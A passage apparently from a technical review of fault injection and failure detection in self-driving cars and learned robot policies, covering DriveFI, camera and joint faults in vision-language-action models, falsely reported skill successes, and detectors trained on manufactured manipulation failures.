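The paper doesn't break down the other 2,600. It describes random errors in module outputs for both driving systems, and some may have been the same types of fault that DriveFI selected. If half of the 2,600 had come from the Apollo candidates, we would expect two hazards, with a 13 percent chance of finding none. The absence of hazards is therefore weak evidence about random selection.

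The contrast shows that random bit flips in a GPU rarely endanger the car, while some incorrect module outputs do if they occur at certain moments. It doesn't show how much DriveFI gains by choosing well from a given list of faults. Comparing the selected faults with all the candidates gives a better estimate of that gain. Hazards followed 82 percent of the selected faults, but the 460 faults known to be hazardous make up only 0.16 percent of the candidates. DriveFI's choices were therefore about 500 times as likely to be dangerous as random choices from the same list, or about 250 times if it missed as many hazardous faults as it found.

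Random selection from this list would produce a hazard about once every 640 simulations, or once every four days. That might be enough for an engineer who wants a few examples, but not for one who wants to find most of the dangerous scenes.

Random bit flips may also imitate real hardware faults poorly. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated stuck-at faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and found that fewer than 40 percent of the resulting bit-flip events affected only one bit. The results are not directly comparable with DriveFI's, because its GPU experiments flipped one or two bits to imitate transient faults, but the finding suggests that a random campaign can still inject the wrong mix of errors.

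### Fairer tests of targeted injection

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared random and targeted injection, using the same kind of fault for both. They flipped two bits in the weights of the neural network in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A modern system of this kind has more than 53 billion such pairs of bits. Unlike a wrong command, a wrong weight stays in memory and affects every later calculation.

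To choose the bits, the researchers identified the 100 weights that most affected the accuracy of the car's predicted path. They then tried flipping individual bits in these weights and kept those that changed the path most in a chosen direction, such as to the left. To choose the time, they waited for a situation in which that change would be dangerous. For example, they injected a fault that caused acceleration when the car was already too close to a slower vehicle. The table shows the share of simulations with each outcome.

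| Bits | Time | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Chosen | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen | Chosen | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing the bits made a very large difference, and choosing the time made a smaller one. With random bits, the results were almost the same as without a fault. The experiment probably understates the importance of timing, because the random times were all between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already in some danger because it was moving fast and getting close to the vehicle ahead.

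The random faults were also at a disadvantage because they always flipped the sign of a weight, while the targeted faults could flip bits in the exponent, which can make a number thousands of times larger. Some of the difference may therefore come from the kind of bit flipped rather than from the search for the most important weights. Choosing at random from all the bits available to the search would have been a fairer comparison.

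Random injection can work well when the faults are large and last a long time. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, injected 5,640 sensor faults into an older version of openpilot at random times and another 5,640 in situations identified as dangerous by a hazard analysis. The faults included false radar readings, rain on the camera image and wrong lane positions. The random faults lasted until the simulation ended, while the targeted ones lasted only until the dangerous situation ended.

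Of the faults that became active, 35.8 percent of the targeted ones and 29.0 percent of the random ones led to hazards. But in about a third of the targeted runs, the researchers injected no fault because the dangerous situation never arose, so the random campaign found more hazards in total, 1,634 compared with 1,316. A careful search gains little when almost a third of active faults are dangerous anyway.

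### Weaknesses without a failure rate

DriveFI's 82 percent is the share of faults that caused a hazard among those the researchers chose because they expected them to be dangerous, not the probability that any given fault in a self-driving car causes a hazard. A better search would raise the figure to 100 percent without making the car any less safe.

The figure of 0.16 percent is the share of known hazards among all candidates, not a failure rate. Every candidate counts equally in this figure, although a missing obstacle may be a thousand times as common as a throttle command stuck at its maximum. The share also depends on which faults the researchers listed. If they had added another 41 fault types that never did any harm, it would have fallen to 0.08 percent without any change to the car. To calculate a failure rate, they would have to weight each fault by how often it occurs on the road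 and each scene by how often cars encounter it.

The random GPU injections come closer to providing a rate. If one bit flip in 800 caused a hazard, the chance of seeing none in 2,400 runs would be only 5 percent, so the true share is probably below one in 800. This estimate applies only to the kinds of bit flip the researchers injected, on the three freeway routes they simulated, and assumes that the backup system handles software crashes. It also doesn't identify which flips would be dangerous.

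Jha and colleagues suggest using DriveFI to find the critical scenes and then injecting random faults only in those. This would show how vulnerable the car is when it has little room to spare. If engineers knew the share of driving time spent in such scenes, they could multiply the result by that share to estimate how much these scenes contribute to the overall risk.

### Scenarios written by a language model

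DriveFI chooses faults within scenarios that someone has already written. Researchers have recently started using large language models to prepare the tests. Abboush (2025) used them in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* to derive fault tests from the written safety requirements for automotive software, so that engineers don't have to choose the type, location and time of each fault by hand.

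In *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), the user chooses the fault's type, timing and severity, and a language model rewrites an existing traffic scenario to include it. The driving software runs on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, connected to a simulator, so the tests can reveal timing problems that simulation alone might miss.

Yuan and Kurdahi had the model generate tests for 600 combinations of scenario and fault. They compared recordings of these tests with recordings of tests prepared by hand, and gave the model feedback until the recordings were similar enough and the fault had a visible effect on safety. They then trained the model on the corrected tests and evaluated it on 200 new combinations.

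For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control modules, 96 percent of the generated scenarios compiled, and 93 percent of those ran to completion. Without the training, the figures were 68 and 81 percent. The training therefore raised the share of scenarios that both compiled and ran to completion from 55 to 89 percent. For a system that steers directly from camera images, it raised that share from 53 to 85 percent.

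The generated tests led to much the same conclusions as the manual tests. Overtaking was the manoeuvre most sensitive to lost camera frames, and bit flips did the most harm in the control module and the least in perception, as in the drone experiments. The figures sometimes differed. When the camera lost 10 percent of its frames, the car completed 54.6 percent of overtaking runs in the manual tests and 62.3 percent in the generated ones.

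These success rates have the same limitation as DriveFI's 82 percent. When a fault had no visible effect during training, the model could receive feedback to make the fault more severe or change its timing. The model therefore learned to write scenarios in which faults have visible effects, and a car that fails in many of them may still mask most faults in ordinary traffic.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that their method reduces the time to prepare tests for one fault type from 12 hours to 10 minutes, a factor of 72. This excludes the work of preparing the manual tests used for training. For a campaign with 20 fault types and 1,000 runs, the estimated total falls from 440 hours to 203, a factor of only 2.16. Setting up and running the tests takes 200 of those 203 hours. Reducing that time requires running fewer tests, which again requires choosing the faults well.

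## Learned robot policies with injected camera, joint and reporting faults

Engineers wrote most of the controllers in the experiments so far by hand, so they could add a rule for a broken sensor, such as stopping the robot if no new camera image arrives for half a second. A learned policy has no such rule. It is often a neural network trained to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations, and if every camera worked during those demonstrations, they do not show what to do when one fails.

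The network produces a movement for any input, even a faulty one. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a set of robustness tests for robot policies, notes that outdated camera images can lead to actions that are individually plausible but wrong for the robot's current situation. A detector that looks for sudden jumps in the commands, like those on the simulated drone, may therefore miss the fault. No specification defines the correct movement for each image, so experimenters mostly judge a fault by how often the robot still completes its task.

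### Bit flips in learned navigation

Early experiments with learned policies used the same bit flips as experiments on hand-written software. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) injected them into simulated robots that learned to navigate by federated reinforcement learning, in which each robot learns by trial and error in its own environment, guided by a numerical reward. After each attempt, or episode, the robot sends its network's weights to a server, which averages them with the other robots' weights and sends the result back. The robots eventually share one policy without sharing their recordings.

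The experiments used 12 robots in small grid mazes and four drones that had to fly as far as possible without colliding. During training, a few flipped bits in an early episode did no lasting harm because later learning corrected them. Many flipped bits in a late episode could destroy what the robots had learned, although further training restored it. Faults on the server did more damage than faults in one robot, because the server passes its own errors on to every robot but averages out the errors of any single robot.

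After the robots finished learning, a bit flip that affected only one action made almost no difference in the mazes, because later actions could correct it. Bit flips in the stored weights were more dangerous.

Wan and colleagues built a different detector for each stage. During training, the detector raises an alarm if a robot's reward falls by more than 25 percent and stays down for 50 consecutive episodes in the mazes, or 200 for the drones. It attributes the fault to a robot if that robot's reward alone falls, and to the server if the rewards of more than half the robots fall. The software then restores an earlier copy of the weights. This method is slow, but it ignores bit flips that don't affect the robots' performance.

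In use, the detector looks for weights more than 10 percent outside the range recorded for their layer, and the software skips calculations that use them. With this check, the success rate in the mazes under faults was up to 3.3 times as high as without it, and the drones flew up to 1.4 times as far. The check added less than 2.7 percent to the running time.

Researchers have since begun to inject faults into vision-language-action models, learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that results from image classifiers don't predict how a robot controlled by such a model will fail, because the robot uses a wrong weight repeatedly while the scene changes. Checking the weights can't detect a broken camera or a jammed joint, because these faults don't change the weights.

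### A black image and a frozen one

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) injected camera faults into two vision-language-action models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia. The models controlled a simulated arm in LIBERO, a widely used set of object-handling tasks for robots. One camera showed the whole scene and another sat on the arm's wrist. The researchers trained one version of each model with proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position, and one without it.

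To imitate a dead camera, they replaced every image from one camera with a black one. To imitate a frozen camera, they kept supplying the image captured when the fault began, while the simulated arm went on moving. The other camera worked normally. The table shows the share of tasks completed when the fault was present from the start. Each figure is based on 450 runs.

| Model | No fault | Scene camera black | Scene camera frozen | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
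|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without proprioception | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without proprioception | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A frozen image therefore lowered success more than a black one, except where success was already zero. The model can partly make up for the information missing from a black image by using the other camera and proprioception, whereas a frozen image supplies information that becomes less accurate as the arm moves.

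The robot also behaved differently when the wrist image was black than when it was frozen. Controlled by π0.5, it displaced an object it wasn't meant to move in 5.3 percent of runs with a black image and 42.7 percent with a frozen one. It exerted a force of more than 100 newtons for a quarter of a second in none of the π0.5 runs with a black image and 36 percent of those with a frozen one. Controlled by GR00T, it exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3 percent of runs with a black image and 82 percent with a frozen one.

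The length of the runs could explain only a small part of the difference. The researchers stopped measuring when the arm completed its task, which almost never happened in the frozen runs. In the same runs, π0.5 succeeded 21.3 percent of the time with the black image. Even if all the displaced objects were in the failed runs, less than 7 percent of the failed runs would have had one.

Suh and colleagues also report that a black wrist image caused more dropped objects than a frozen one when the fault began after the gripper had closed. The difference was clear in the models without proprioception. π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7 percent of runs with a black image and 6.7 percent with a frozen one, and GR00T did so in 42.7 and 6.7 percent. With proprioception, the differences were three and four runs out of 150, which could easily be due to chance.

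Results were similar on a real WidowX arm, which had to put a block in a bowl in ten trials per condition. π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials without a fault, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen one and none with either wrist fault. In two of the nine successful trials with the black image, the arm touched something it shouldn't have, so the success rate alone does not reflect all of the fault's effects.

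### Is a frozen image harder to notice?

A frozen image is less obviously wrong than a black one because it is an ordinary picture that was correct when the camera took it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActFovea* that when an image hardly changes, the camera may have stopped updating or the robot may just have paused.

The movement commands give this idea some support. Suh and colleagues compared the commands' direction with that in a matching fault-free run, using a similarity score that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the first second with a frozen wrist image, the directions were almost the same, with a median score of 1.00 for π0.5 and 0.99 for GR00T. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the median scores were −0.10 and 0.07, which means the commands' direction bore little relation to that of the fault-free run.

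However, a black wrist image was almost as hard to recognise from the direction of movement in the first second, with scores of 0.99 and 0.98. The black image affected the gripper more clearly, making it switch between opening and closing more often than normal. By the time the frozen image had changed the commands, a detector in use would have no matching fault-free run to compare them with.

A frozen image is harder for the model to cope with than a black one, but a separate check can easily detect both from the images alone. Suh and colleagues trigger one of their remedies when every pixel is zero or the image is identical to the previous one the model received. Noise should make two separate images from a real camera differ slightly, so an exact repetition is good evidence of a fault. π0.5 requests a new image every quarter of a second, so the check needs only about that long to detect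 a frozen camera.

This check would miss a camera whose images keep changing but arrive two seconds late. Yu and colleagues use a more general method, which checks whether movement in the images fits the robot's joint measurements and recent commands. In tests with π0, an earlier model in the same family, their system stopped the arm safely in every trial with frozen images. When the images arrived late, the system corrected them, which raised the success rate from 76.2 to 86.0 percent. The success rate without a disturbance did not fall, so any false alarms did little harm to the task.

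### When the right alarm leads to the wrong remedy

After an alarm, Suh and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the faulty image with an average over many normal images. When the scene camera was frozen from the start, this raised the number of tasks π0.5 completed from 9 to 102 out of 150. But when the wrist camera froze as the arm was grasping an object, the replacement lowered the number from 103 to 71, even though the alarm was correct. A detector's coverage and latency don't measure such effects, which occur after the alarm.

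The researchers also trained π0.5 with black images from one camera in 20 percent of the examples. Training with black scene images raised success with that fault from 22 to 94 percent. It also raised success with frozen scene images from 2.7 to 53 percent, although the training data contained no frozen images. The s-bot experiments did not include this kind of test on a new fault type.

Training with one fault doesn't always help a model handle another. Training GR00T with black wrist images raised its success rate with that fault from 8.0 to 93.3 percent on one group of tasks, but the model still failed every run with a frozen wrist image. A tester who injected only black images would have concluded that the model could handle a broken wrist camera.

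### Locked and stiff joints

Unlike a camera fault, which corrupts the policy's input, a joint fault changes how the robot carries out the policy's commands. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the models π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO tasks. They locked one of the simulated arm's seven joints, limited it to a small part of its range or increased its friction. They also developed a correction method called J-PARC (Joint-level Physical-fault Aware Residual Calibrator). The table shows success rates averaged over the seven joints, with 2,000 runs for each joint and condition.

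| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with J-PARC | π0.5 | π0.5 with J-PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95.8% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| 5% of normal range | 56.4% | 59.6% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| 3% of normal range | 52.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Locked | 42.3% | 46.8% | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| 150 times normal friction | 52.4% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 66.6% |
| 300 times normal friction | 46.4% | 50.4% | 55.1% | 59.2% |

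The averages don't show the large differences between joints. π0.5 still succeeded in 86.9 percent of runs when joint 5, near the gripper, was locked, but it failed every run when the locked joint was joint 1, which mainly raises and lowers the arm. The averages also count every joint equally, regardless of how often each one fails in use.

An arm with a locked joint may be physically unable to complete the task. Jo and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the failures, because the models also failed often with a stiff joint, which can in principle still reach every position. But friction at 300 times the normal level may have stopped most joints from moving much. For every joint except joint 1, π0.5's success rate at this friction level was within 7 percentage points of its rate with the joint locked, and OpenVLA-OFT's was within 3.

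Their other results are better evidence. When they locked a joint for part of a run and then released it, longer locks led to lower success, even though the arm was working again. The fault had moved the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't recover. With joint 2 locked, J-PARC also raised π0.5's success from 37.5 to 56.1 percent, so the arm must have been able to complete many of the tasks that π0.5 alone had failed.

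### A detector and a remedy from the same faults

J-PARC leaves the original policy unchanged and adds two smaller networks. It works as follows:

1. The policy plans its next eight actions as usual.
2. The first network, the encoder, receives the joints' movements over the last six steps and condenses them into a list of numbers that describes the likely fault.
3. The second network, the calibrator, receives this list, the arm's current state, the planned actions and a record of recent commands and corrections.
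4. The calibrator adds a correction to the direction and size of each planned movement. It doesn't change the gripper commands or the rotation of the hand.

The encoder is essentially a fault detector, trained on labelled runs to decide whether a joint was faulty and, if so, which one. For example, if the policy keeps commanding movement but one joint never turns, the recent joint movements should reveal the fault.

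To train the calibrator, the researchers ran each task from the same starting position with and without a locked joint. Let *x*ₖ be the gripper's position at step *k* of the faulty run and *r*ₖ the position in the fault-free run. If *x*ₖ is within two centimetres of *r*ₖ₊₁, the next point on the fault-free path, the calibrator should leave the command alone. Otherwise, the target command is

α (*r*ₖ₊₁ − *x*ₖ), where α = |*a*ₖ| / |*r*ₖ₊₁ − *r*ₖ|

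Here, *a*ₖ is the policy's movement command, and α converts distance into command units. The calibrator learns to predict the difference between the target command and *a*ₖ. For instance, if a locked joint puts the gripper five centimetres to the left of the fault-free path, the target command moves it back to the right.

The injected faults therefore train both a detector and a remedy, but the detector seems to contribute little. Across the five joints used in training, π0.5 succeeded in 66.7 percent of runs with a locked joint. A calibrator without the encoder or the record of recent steps raised the success rate to 71.1 percent, adding the encoder raised it to 72.3 percent, and adding the record as well raised it to 76.2 percent. The record may also contain information about the fault, so it is uncertain how much the encoder contributes.

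Knowing which joint has failed isn't enough. The researchers also tried a standard method that calculates how the remaining joints can produce the intended movement. They specified which joint was locked, but π0.5's average success fell slightly, from 48.4 to 46.8 percent. The method corrects each step separately, so small errors can accumulate until the arm is far from its normal path.

J-PARC was trained only on locked joints but also helped with stiff ones. Jo and colleagues present this as success on an unseen fault, but if the stiff joints hardly moved, the fault was much like the locked joints in training. J-PARC made almost no difference when joint 1 or 3 was locked. They had left these joints out of its training because faults in them often made the task nearly impossible.

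The larger obstacle is the need for fault-free reference runs. A simulator can start two runs from the same state, but on a real robot someone has to put every object back in place. The method also assumes that the fault-free run shows a good way to do the task, which may not hold if the policy sometimes fails on a healthy robot. The best path for a damaged arm may also be quite different from a healthy arm's path, so pulling the arm back towards the healthy path could be a mistake.

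The researchers tested J-PARC on a real WidowX AI arm that had to pick up a bowl and move it. With joint 4 or 5 locked, π0.5 failed every trial on its own and succeeded in most with J-PARC. They didn't test the other joints, because faults there made the task nearly impossible or could have damaged the robot. The results are encouraging, but they cover only one task and two joints, so it's unclear whether the method would work on other real tasks.

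### Skills that report success too early

Some robots use a language model to choose between ready-made skills, such as driving to an object or pressing a button. The model often doesn't receive the camera images and has to rely on each skill's report. A wrong report can then cause a failure even if the model's next choice is sensible given that report.

*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) injects faults in a text-based simulation. Its agent combines a language model with behaviour trees, fixed programs that run each skill and repeatedly check whether it may continue. Some faults produce an accurate error message, such as a blocked route. Others make a skill report success although it did not finish. For example, the navigation skill may report that the robot has arrived when it is at the wrong viewpoint.

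Suppose the robot has to press three buttons to open a safe. The second press stops short of the button, but the skill reports success. If the agent trusts the report, it presses the third button and then either finds the safe still locked or declares the task complete without looking. If it checks the second button before moving on, it can press it again. The simulation scores the actual outcome, so the agent gets no credit for a task that is complete only in the reports.

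The evaluation covered 161 tasks, each run three times, with and without faults. It compared BT-Agent with ReAct, an established method in which the language model writes out its reasoning before choosing each action. The table shows the share of tasks completed with language models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

| Model size | BT-Agent, no fault | BT-Agent, faults | ReAct, no fault | ReAct, faults |
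|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 51.6% | 42.2% | 41.4% | 34.8% |
| 9 billion | 54.7% | 52.4% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| 27 billion | 62.9% | 56.7% | 62.9% | 54.9% |

BT-Agent had a higher success rate than ReAct with faults at every model size, but this doesn't always mean that it handled them better. With the smallest model, faults lowered BT-Agent's success rate by 9.4 percentage points and ReAct's by 6.6, but BT-Agent stayed ahead because it had a large enough lead without faults. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the two had equal success rates without faults and BT-Agent was 1.8 points ahead with them, which is better evidence of a small advantage in handling faults.

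These figures combine false success reports with all the other faults, so they don't show how often either agent checked an outcome. In the one pair of runs that Hübel and colleagues describe in detail, the fault was a blocked route. BT-Agent chose another viewpoint, while ReAct kept trying the blocked one. BT-Agent responded better to a known problem, but that is a different ability from checking a report of success. To test the two abilities separately, researchers could inject the same incomplete button press in two runs, with an accurate report in one and a false report of success in the other. Detectors of dropped or missed objects could also give the agent evidence that doesn't depend on the skill's report.

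The researchers injected these faults only in the text simulation, where the other observations are more reliable than those of a real robot. To see how much this matters, they repeated 39 of the tasks, without injected faults, in Habitat, a simulator with camera images and physical movement. Only 57.3 percent of the runs that succeeded in text also succeeded in Habitat. In one Habitat task, two of the robot's skills gave conflicting reports about whether a wallet was visible in the same image. An agent that checks a report may therefore get a second wrong answer.

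## Failure detectors trained on manufactured manipulation failures

A failure detector has to learn what a failed task looks like before it can report to an agent whether, for example, the robot picked up a cup. Injecting faults into cameras and joints produces only some of the examples it needs, because learned policies often fail even when all the hardware works.

In the camera experiments, π0.5 failed about 7 percent of its tasks without any fault. Small changes in the surroundings can make such failures much more common. In Agia (2026), *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a policy controlling two simulated robots managed to close a box in 91 percent of attempts with boxes like those in its training data, but in only 41 percent with boxes of other sizes and proportions.

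Somebody has to judge from the outcome whether a manipulation task went wrong, because these failures have no broken part and no moment of injection. Running the policy until it has failed often enough is slow and can damage the robot or its surroundings, and existing collections of recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Several groups therefore manufacture failed tasks, such as a missed grasp or a cup in the wrong place.

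### Turning successes into failures

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) start from completed tasks. They divide each task into steps, such as grasping a cup, and change something so that a step fails. Their collection has more than 36,000 examples, about half of them failures.

Some of the examples come from RLBench, a simulator of everyday tasks for a robot arm. The researchers took 52 tasks with scripted movements that succeed, picked a step at random and changed it in one of four ways:

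- The gripper reaches the object but doesn't close.
- The gripper closes in slightly the wrong place and misses.
- The robot handles the wrong object.
- The right object ends up in the wrong place or state.

The simulator then carries out the altered step, so the images show what the mistake would lead to.

The other examples come from BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of real robots. The researchers couldn't rerun the recordings with different movements and considered image-editing models too unreliable to fake them, so they kept the recorded movements and changed the instructions. For example, if the robot put a spoon in a pot, the new instruction might be to put it beside the pot. They also made failures by keeping the instruction and replacing the image from after the step with the one from before it, so that the robot appeared to have achieved nothing.

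About a third of the examples concern plans instead of movements. To make a faulty plan, the researchers removed a step, changed the order, added a contradictory step, or had a language model substitute a wrong object or destination.

To check how representative the manufactured failures were, they also let a policy attempt 92 simulated tasks and examined three of its failures in each. The kinds of failure and their proportions were similar to those in the manufactured set. This is more than many fault-injection studies do, but it covers only one policy, in simulation.

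The detector, also called Guardian, is a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. It receives the instruction and the images from before and after a step, then writes a short analysis and states whether the step succeeded. To check a plan, it receives the plan and an image of the starting position.

### Simulated failures, real images

Pacaud and colleagues trained the same model on different parts of the collection and tested it on three sets of real images that it had not seen. The table shows the share of correct answers.

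| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated failures and successes | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Altered real recordings | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on both simulated data and real recordings gave the best result on every test set. Training only in simulation made the model worse on RoboVQA. Training only on real recordings gave a lower score on UR5-Fail, although that difference of about 14 answers out of 280 could be due to chance.

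Combining the two sources probably improved accuracy because the simulation includes missed grasps and the recordings provide the realistic images it lacks. Every movement in the recordings succeeded, so they never show the gripper closing on empty air. Some of the improvement may also come from having more examples, since accuracy rose steadily as the combined training set grew.

The test sets differ in how natural their failures are. In RoboFail, people staged them by remote control. In UR5-Fail, the failed movements come from a policy that failed on a real arm, but the researchers made the faulty plans with the same procedure they used for the training data. Guardian judged 77 percent of the UR5-Fail movements correctly, the same as GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without this training. It did better than GPT-4o on the UR5-Fail plans (89 versus 85 percent) and on RoboFail's staged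 movements (86 versus 80 percent).

Its lead over GPT-4o therefore disappeared where the failures were most natural. Training raised the smaller model's overall score on UR5-Fail by 10 points, but that score combines movements and plans, so it doesn't show how much the training helped with genuine failures.

Across four test sets, Guardian detected 76 percent of failed movements and raised false alarms for 9 percent of successful ones. It caught 89 percent of inaccurate grasps and pushes but only 61 percent of cases where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. In one example, it detected that the robot had moved a pot to the correct burner but missed that the pot was above the burner instead of below it.

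The detector's best result was 96 percent, for steps that achieved nothing. This figure is less impressive if each example is the same image used twice, because the detector could have learned to recognise an exact copy, as the check for a frozen camera does, rather than a lack of progress. In a real failure, camera noise alone would make the two images differ, and the arm would normally have moved a little too.

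The researchers also used Guardian to check a real robot arm's work. After each alarm, the robot could try again, up to three times. In the table's perturbed trials, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one.

| Checker | Normal trials completed (of 60) | Perturbed trials completed (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| The same model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

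Any checker gives the robot extra attempts, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows. Guardian's training clearly helped. Without it, the checker may have done harm in normal trials, because a false alarm makes the robot repeat a step it has already completed.

### The right movement for a different instruction

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) manufactures failures by pairing recordings of successful tasks with instructions for similar tasks, leaving the movements and images unchanged. For example, a recording of a robot turning a red block to the right becomes a failure when the instruction is to turn it to the left. Half of the examples are made this way, and the other half keep their original instructions.

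The researchers trained a small vision-language model on such pairs from CALVIN, a simulator with 34 tasks. They attached three classifiers to different layers of the model and combined their outputs with the model's own by a weighted vote. The detector classified 91 percent of new simulated examples correctly with one camera view and 88 percent with two.

They then tested the detector on real recordings from a collection called DROID. They manufactured these test failures too, by pairing real footage with the wrong instructions. The underlying model in every version of the detector had learned from simulated pairs, but the researchers trained the additional classifiers on simulated pairs, real pairs or both. The table shows the results with two camera views, converted from the published precision and recall into numbers of recordings.

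| Detector | Real successes recognised (of 138) | Real mismatches detected (of 138) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no failure training | 103 | 39 | 51% |
| Classifiers trained in simulation | 44 | 127 | 62% |
| Classifiers trained on both | 71 | 118 | 68% |
| Classifiers trained on real footage | 96 | 109 | 74% |

Recall fell from 0.75 in the original model to 0.32 in the one trained only in simulation. Grislain and colleagues interpret this as the model struggling to recognise real failures. However, they label successes as 1 and failures as 0, and elsewhere in the paper they treat recall as the share of successes the model recognises. On that reading, which the table uses, the simulation-trained detector caught nearly all the failures but also classified 94 of the 138 successes as failures. In simulation, it misclassified only 8 percent of successes.

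This resembles the result for the robot arm's network, which learned from simulated motor faults and then classified every healthy run of the real arm as faulty. DROID's real footage has more clutter and less stable camera views than the simulation, and the detector may have treated these differences as signs of failure.

I-FailSense's classifiers performed best when trained only on real footage, and adding simulated footage made the results worse. In contrast, adding simulated examples helped Guardian. One difference is that Guardian's simulated failures included missed grasps, which its real examples lacked. I-FailSense's simulated and real examples contained the same kind of failure, so the simulation added unfamiliar images but no new kind of mistake.

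Even the best version was no better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger general-purpose model that judged 75 percent of the real examples correctly without any training on failures.

The paper also reports that the simulation-trained detector caught 89 percent of failures in a different simulator, although most of these were missed grasps, slips and other physical mistakes that it had not trained on. A detector called AHA, which had trained on such mistakes, caught 70 percent. But all 400 examples in this test were failures, so the test could not measure false alarms. The simulation-trained detector flagged about 80 percent of all the real recordings, both successes and failures, so its high score in the second simulator may partly reflect a tendency to flag unfamiliar scenes.

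### Moving a recorded failure into a new scene

Guardian and I-FailSense make failures from successes. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) starts from recorded failures and shows them in new scenes using a generative video model, which predicts how a scene will look after a given robot movement.

The main experiment used a two-armed robot that picks up a reel of electronic parts, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. For training, the researchers had 66 real episodes, of which 37 were clean and 29 contained a missed pickup, a slip or a drop during the handover. They expanded this set as follows:

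1. They trained the video model on the successful and failed episodes, so that it learned how this robot's movements change the scene.
2. They chose a failed episode as the donor and a successful one as the host, both at a similar stage of the task.
3. They inserted the donor's movement into the host's, starting from the position of the host's arms.
4. The video model generated a clip of about three seconds from the host's first image and the combined movement.
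5. Language models that can process images labelled what happened in the clip, and people checked the clips and removed unsuitable ones.

The fifth step matters because the same movement can have different results in different scenes. A gripper that opens early drops the reel on the table in one scene and in a box in another, and in a third it may not be holding a reel. The researchers therefore label each clip by what happens in it, not by what they intended. In the s-bot experiments, by contrast, the label depended on when the fault was injected, even if the fault had no visible effect.

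The researchers paired each of 27 donors with two hosts and generated two clips from each pair, for a total of 108. Of these, 75 showed usable failures, including six that differed from the intended failure.

They then trained detectors with and without these clips and tested them on a separate recording session with 41 clean episodes and 33 episodes containing 36 failures. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks moments of failure above other moments, and the best possible score is 1.

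| Training data | Failures detected (of 36) | Clean episodes with a false alarm (of 41) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training for this task | 25 | 41 | 0.04 |
| 66 real episodes | 28 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 66 real episodes and 75 generated clips | 33 | 0 | 0.51 |

The results are encouraging because the detector trained with generated clips caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms, which a change of threshold alone could not have achieved. But the numbers are small. Even if that detector caught every failure the other one did, plus five more, the difference could be chance. When two equally good detectors disagree on five failures, all five disagreements favor the same detector about 6 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to the five false alarms.

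The detectors' training differed in more than the use of generated clips. The table shows the better of two detectors trained only on real data. The better one had five normal examples for every failure example, while the other had equal numbers and caught only 21 failures. Changing the balance of the real data therefore added seven detections, more than the five-detection difference between the better real-only detector and the one trained with generated clips. The number of training steps also differed.

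Santhosh and colleagues also corrected some test labels and excluded some recordings after inspecting false alarms. They scored every detector on the same final set, but they don't say which detectors' false alarms prompted the changes. If they mainly inspected false alarms from the detector trained with generated clips, the changes could have favoured it.

In a second experiment with three other tasks, two sizes of a general vision-language model were trained with and without generated examples. The examples improved accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and task. For putting a can in a drawer, they raised the smaller model's accuracy from 84 to 97 percent. For putting test tubes in a rack, its accuracy stayed at 58.5 percent, so more examples don't necessarily help with a failure that is hard to see.

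The method copies recorded failures, so it can show a dropped reel in 26 different scenes but can't produce a kind of failure that no one has recorded. The test also doesn't show how the detector would handle a new kind of failure, because the researchers excluded a recording of a drop during transport, which was outside their three failure categories.

### Sentinel: inconsistent plans and lack of progress

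A detector that learns only from successful runs avoids the problem of imitating failures. Some of these detectors, like the drone's autoencoder, flag unusual data, so they can mistake an unusual success for a failure.

Agia describes Sentinel, a system he and his colleagues first published in 2024, which looks for two other signs. One part checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan, and the other checks whether the robot is making progress.

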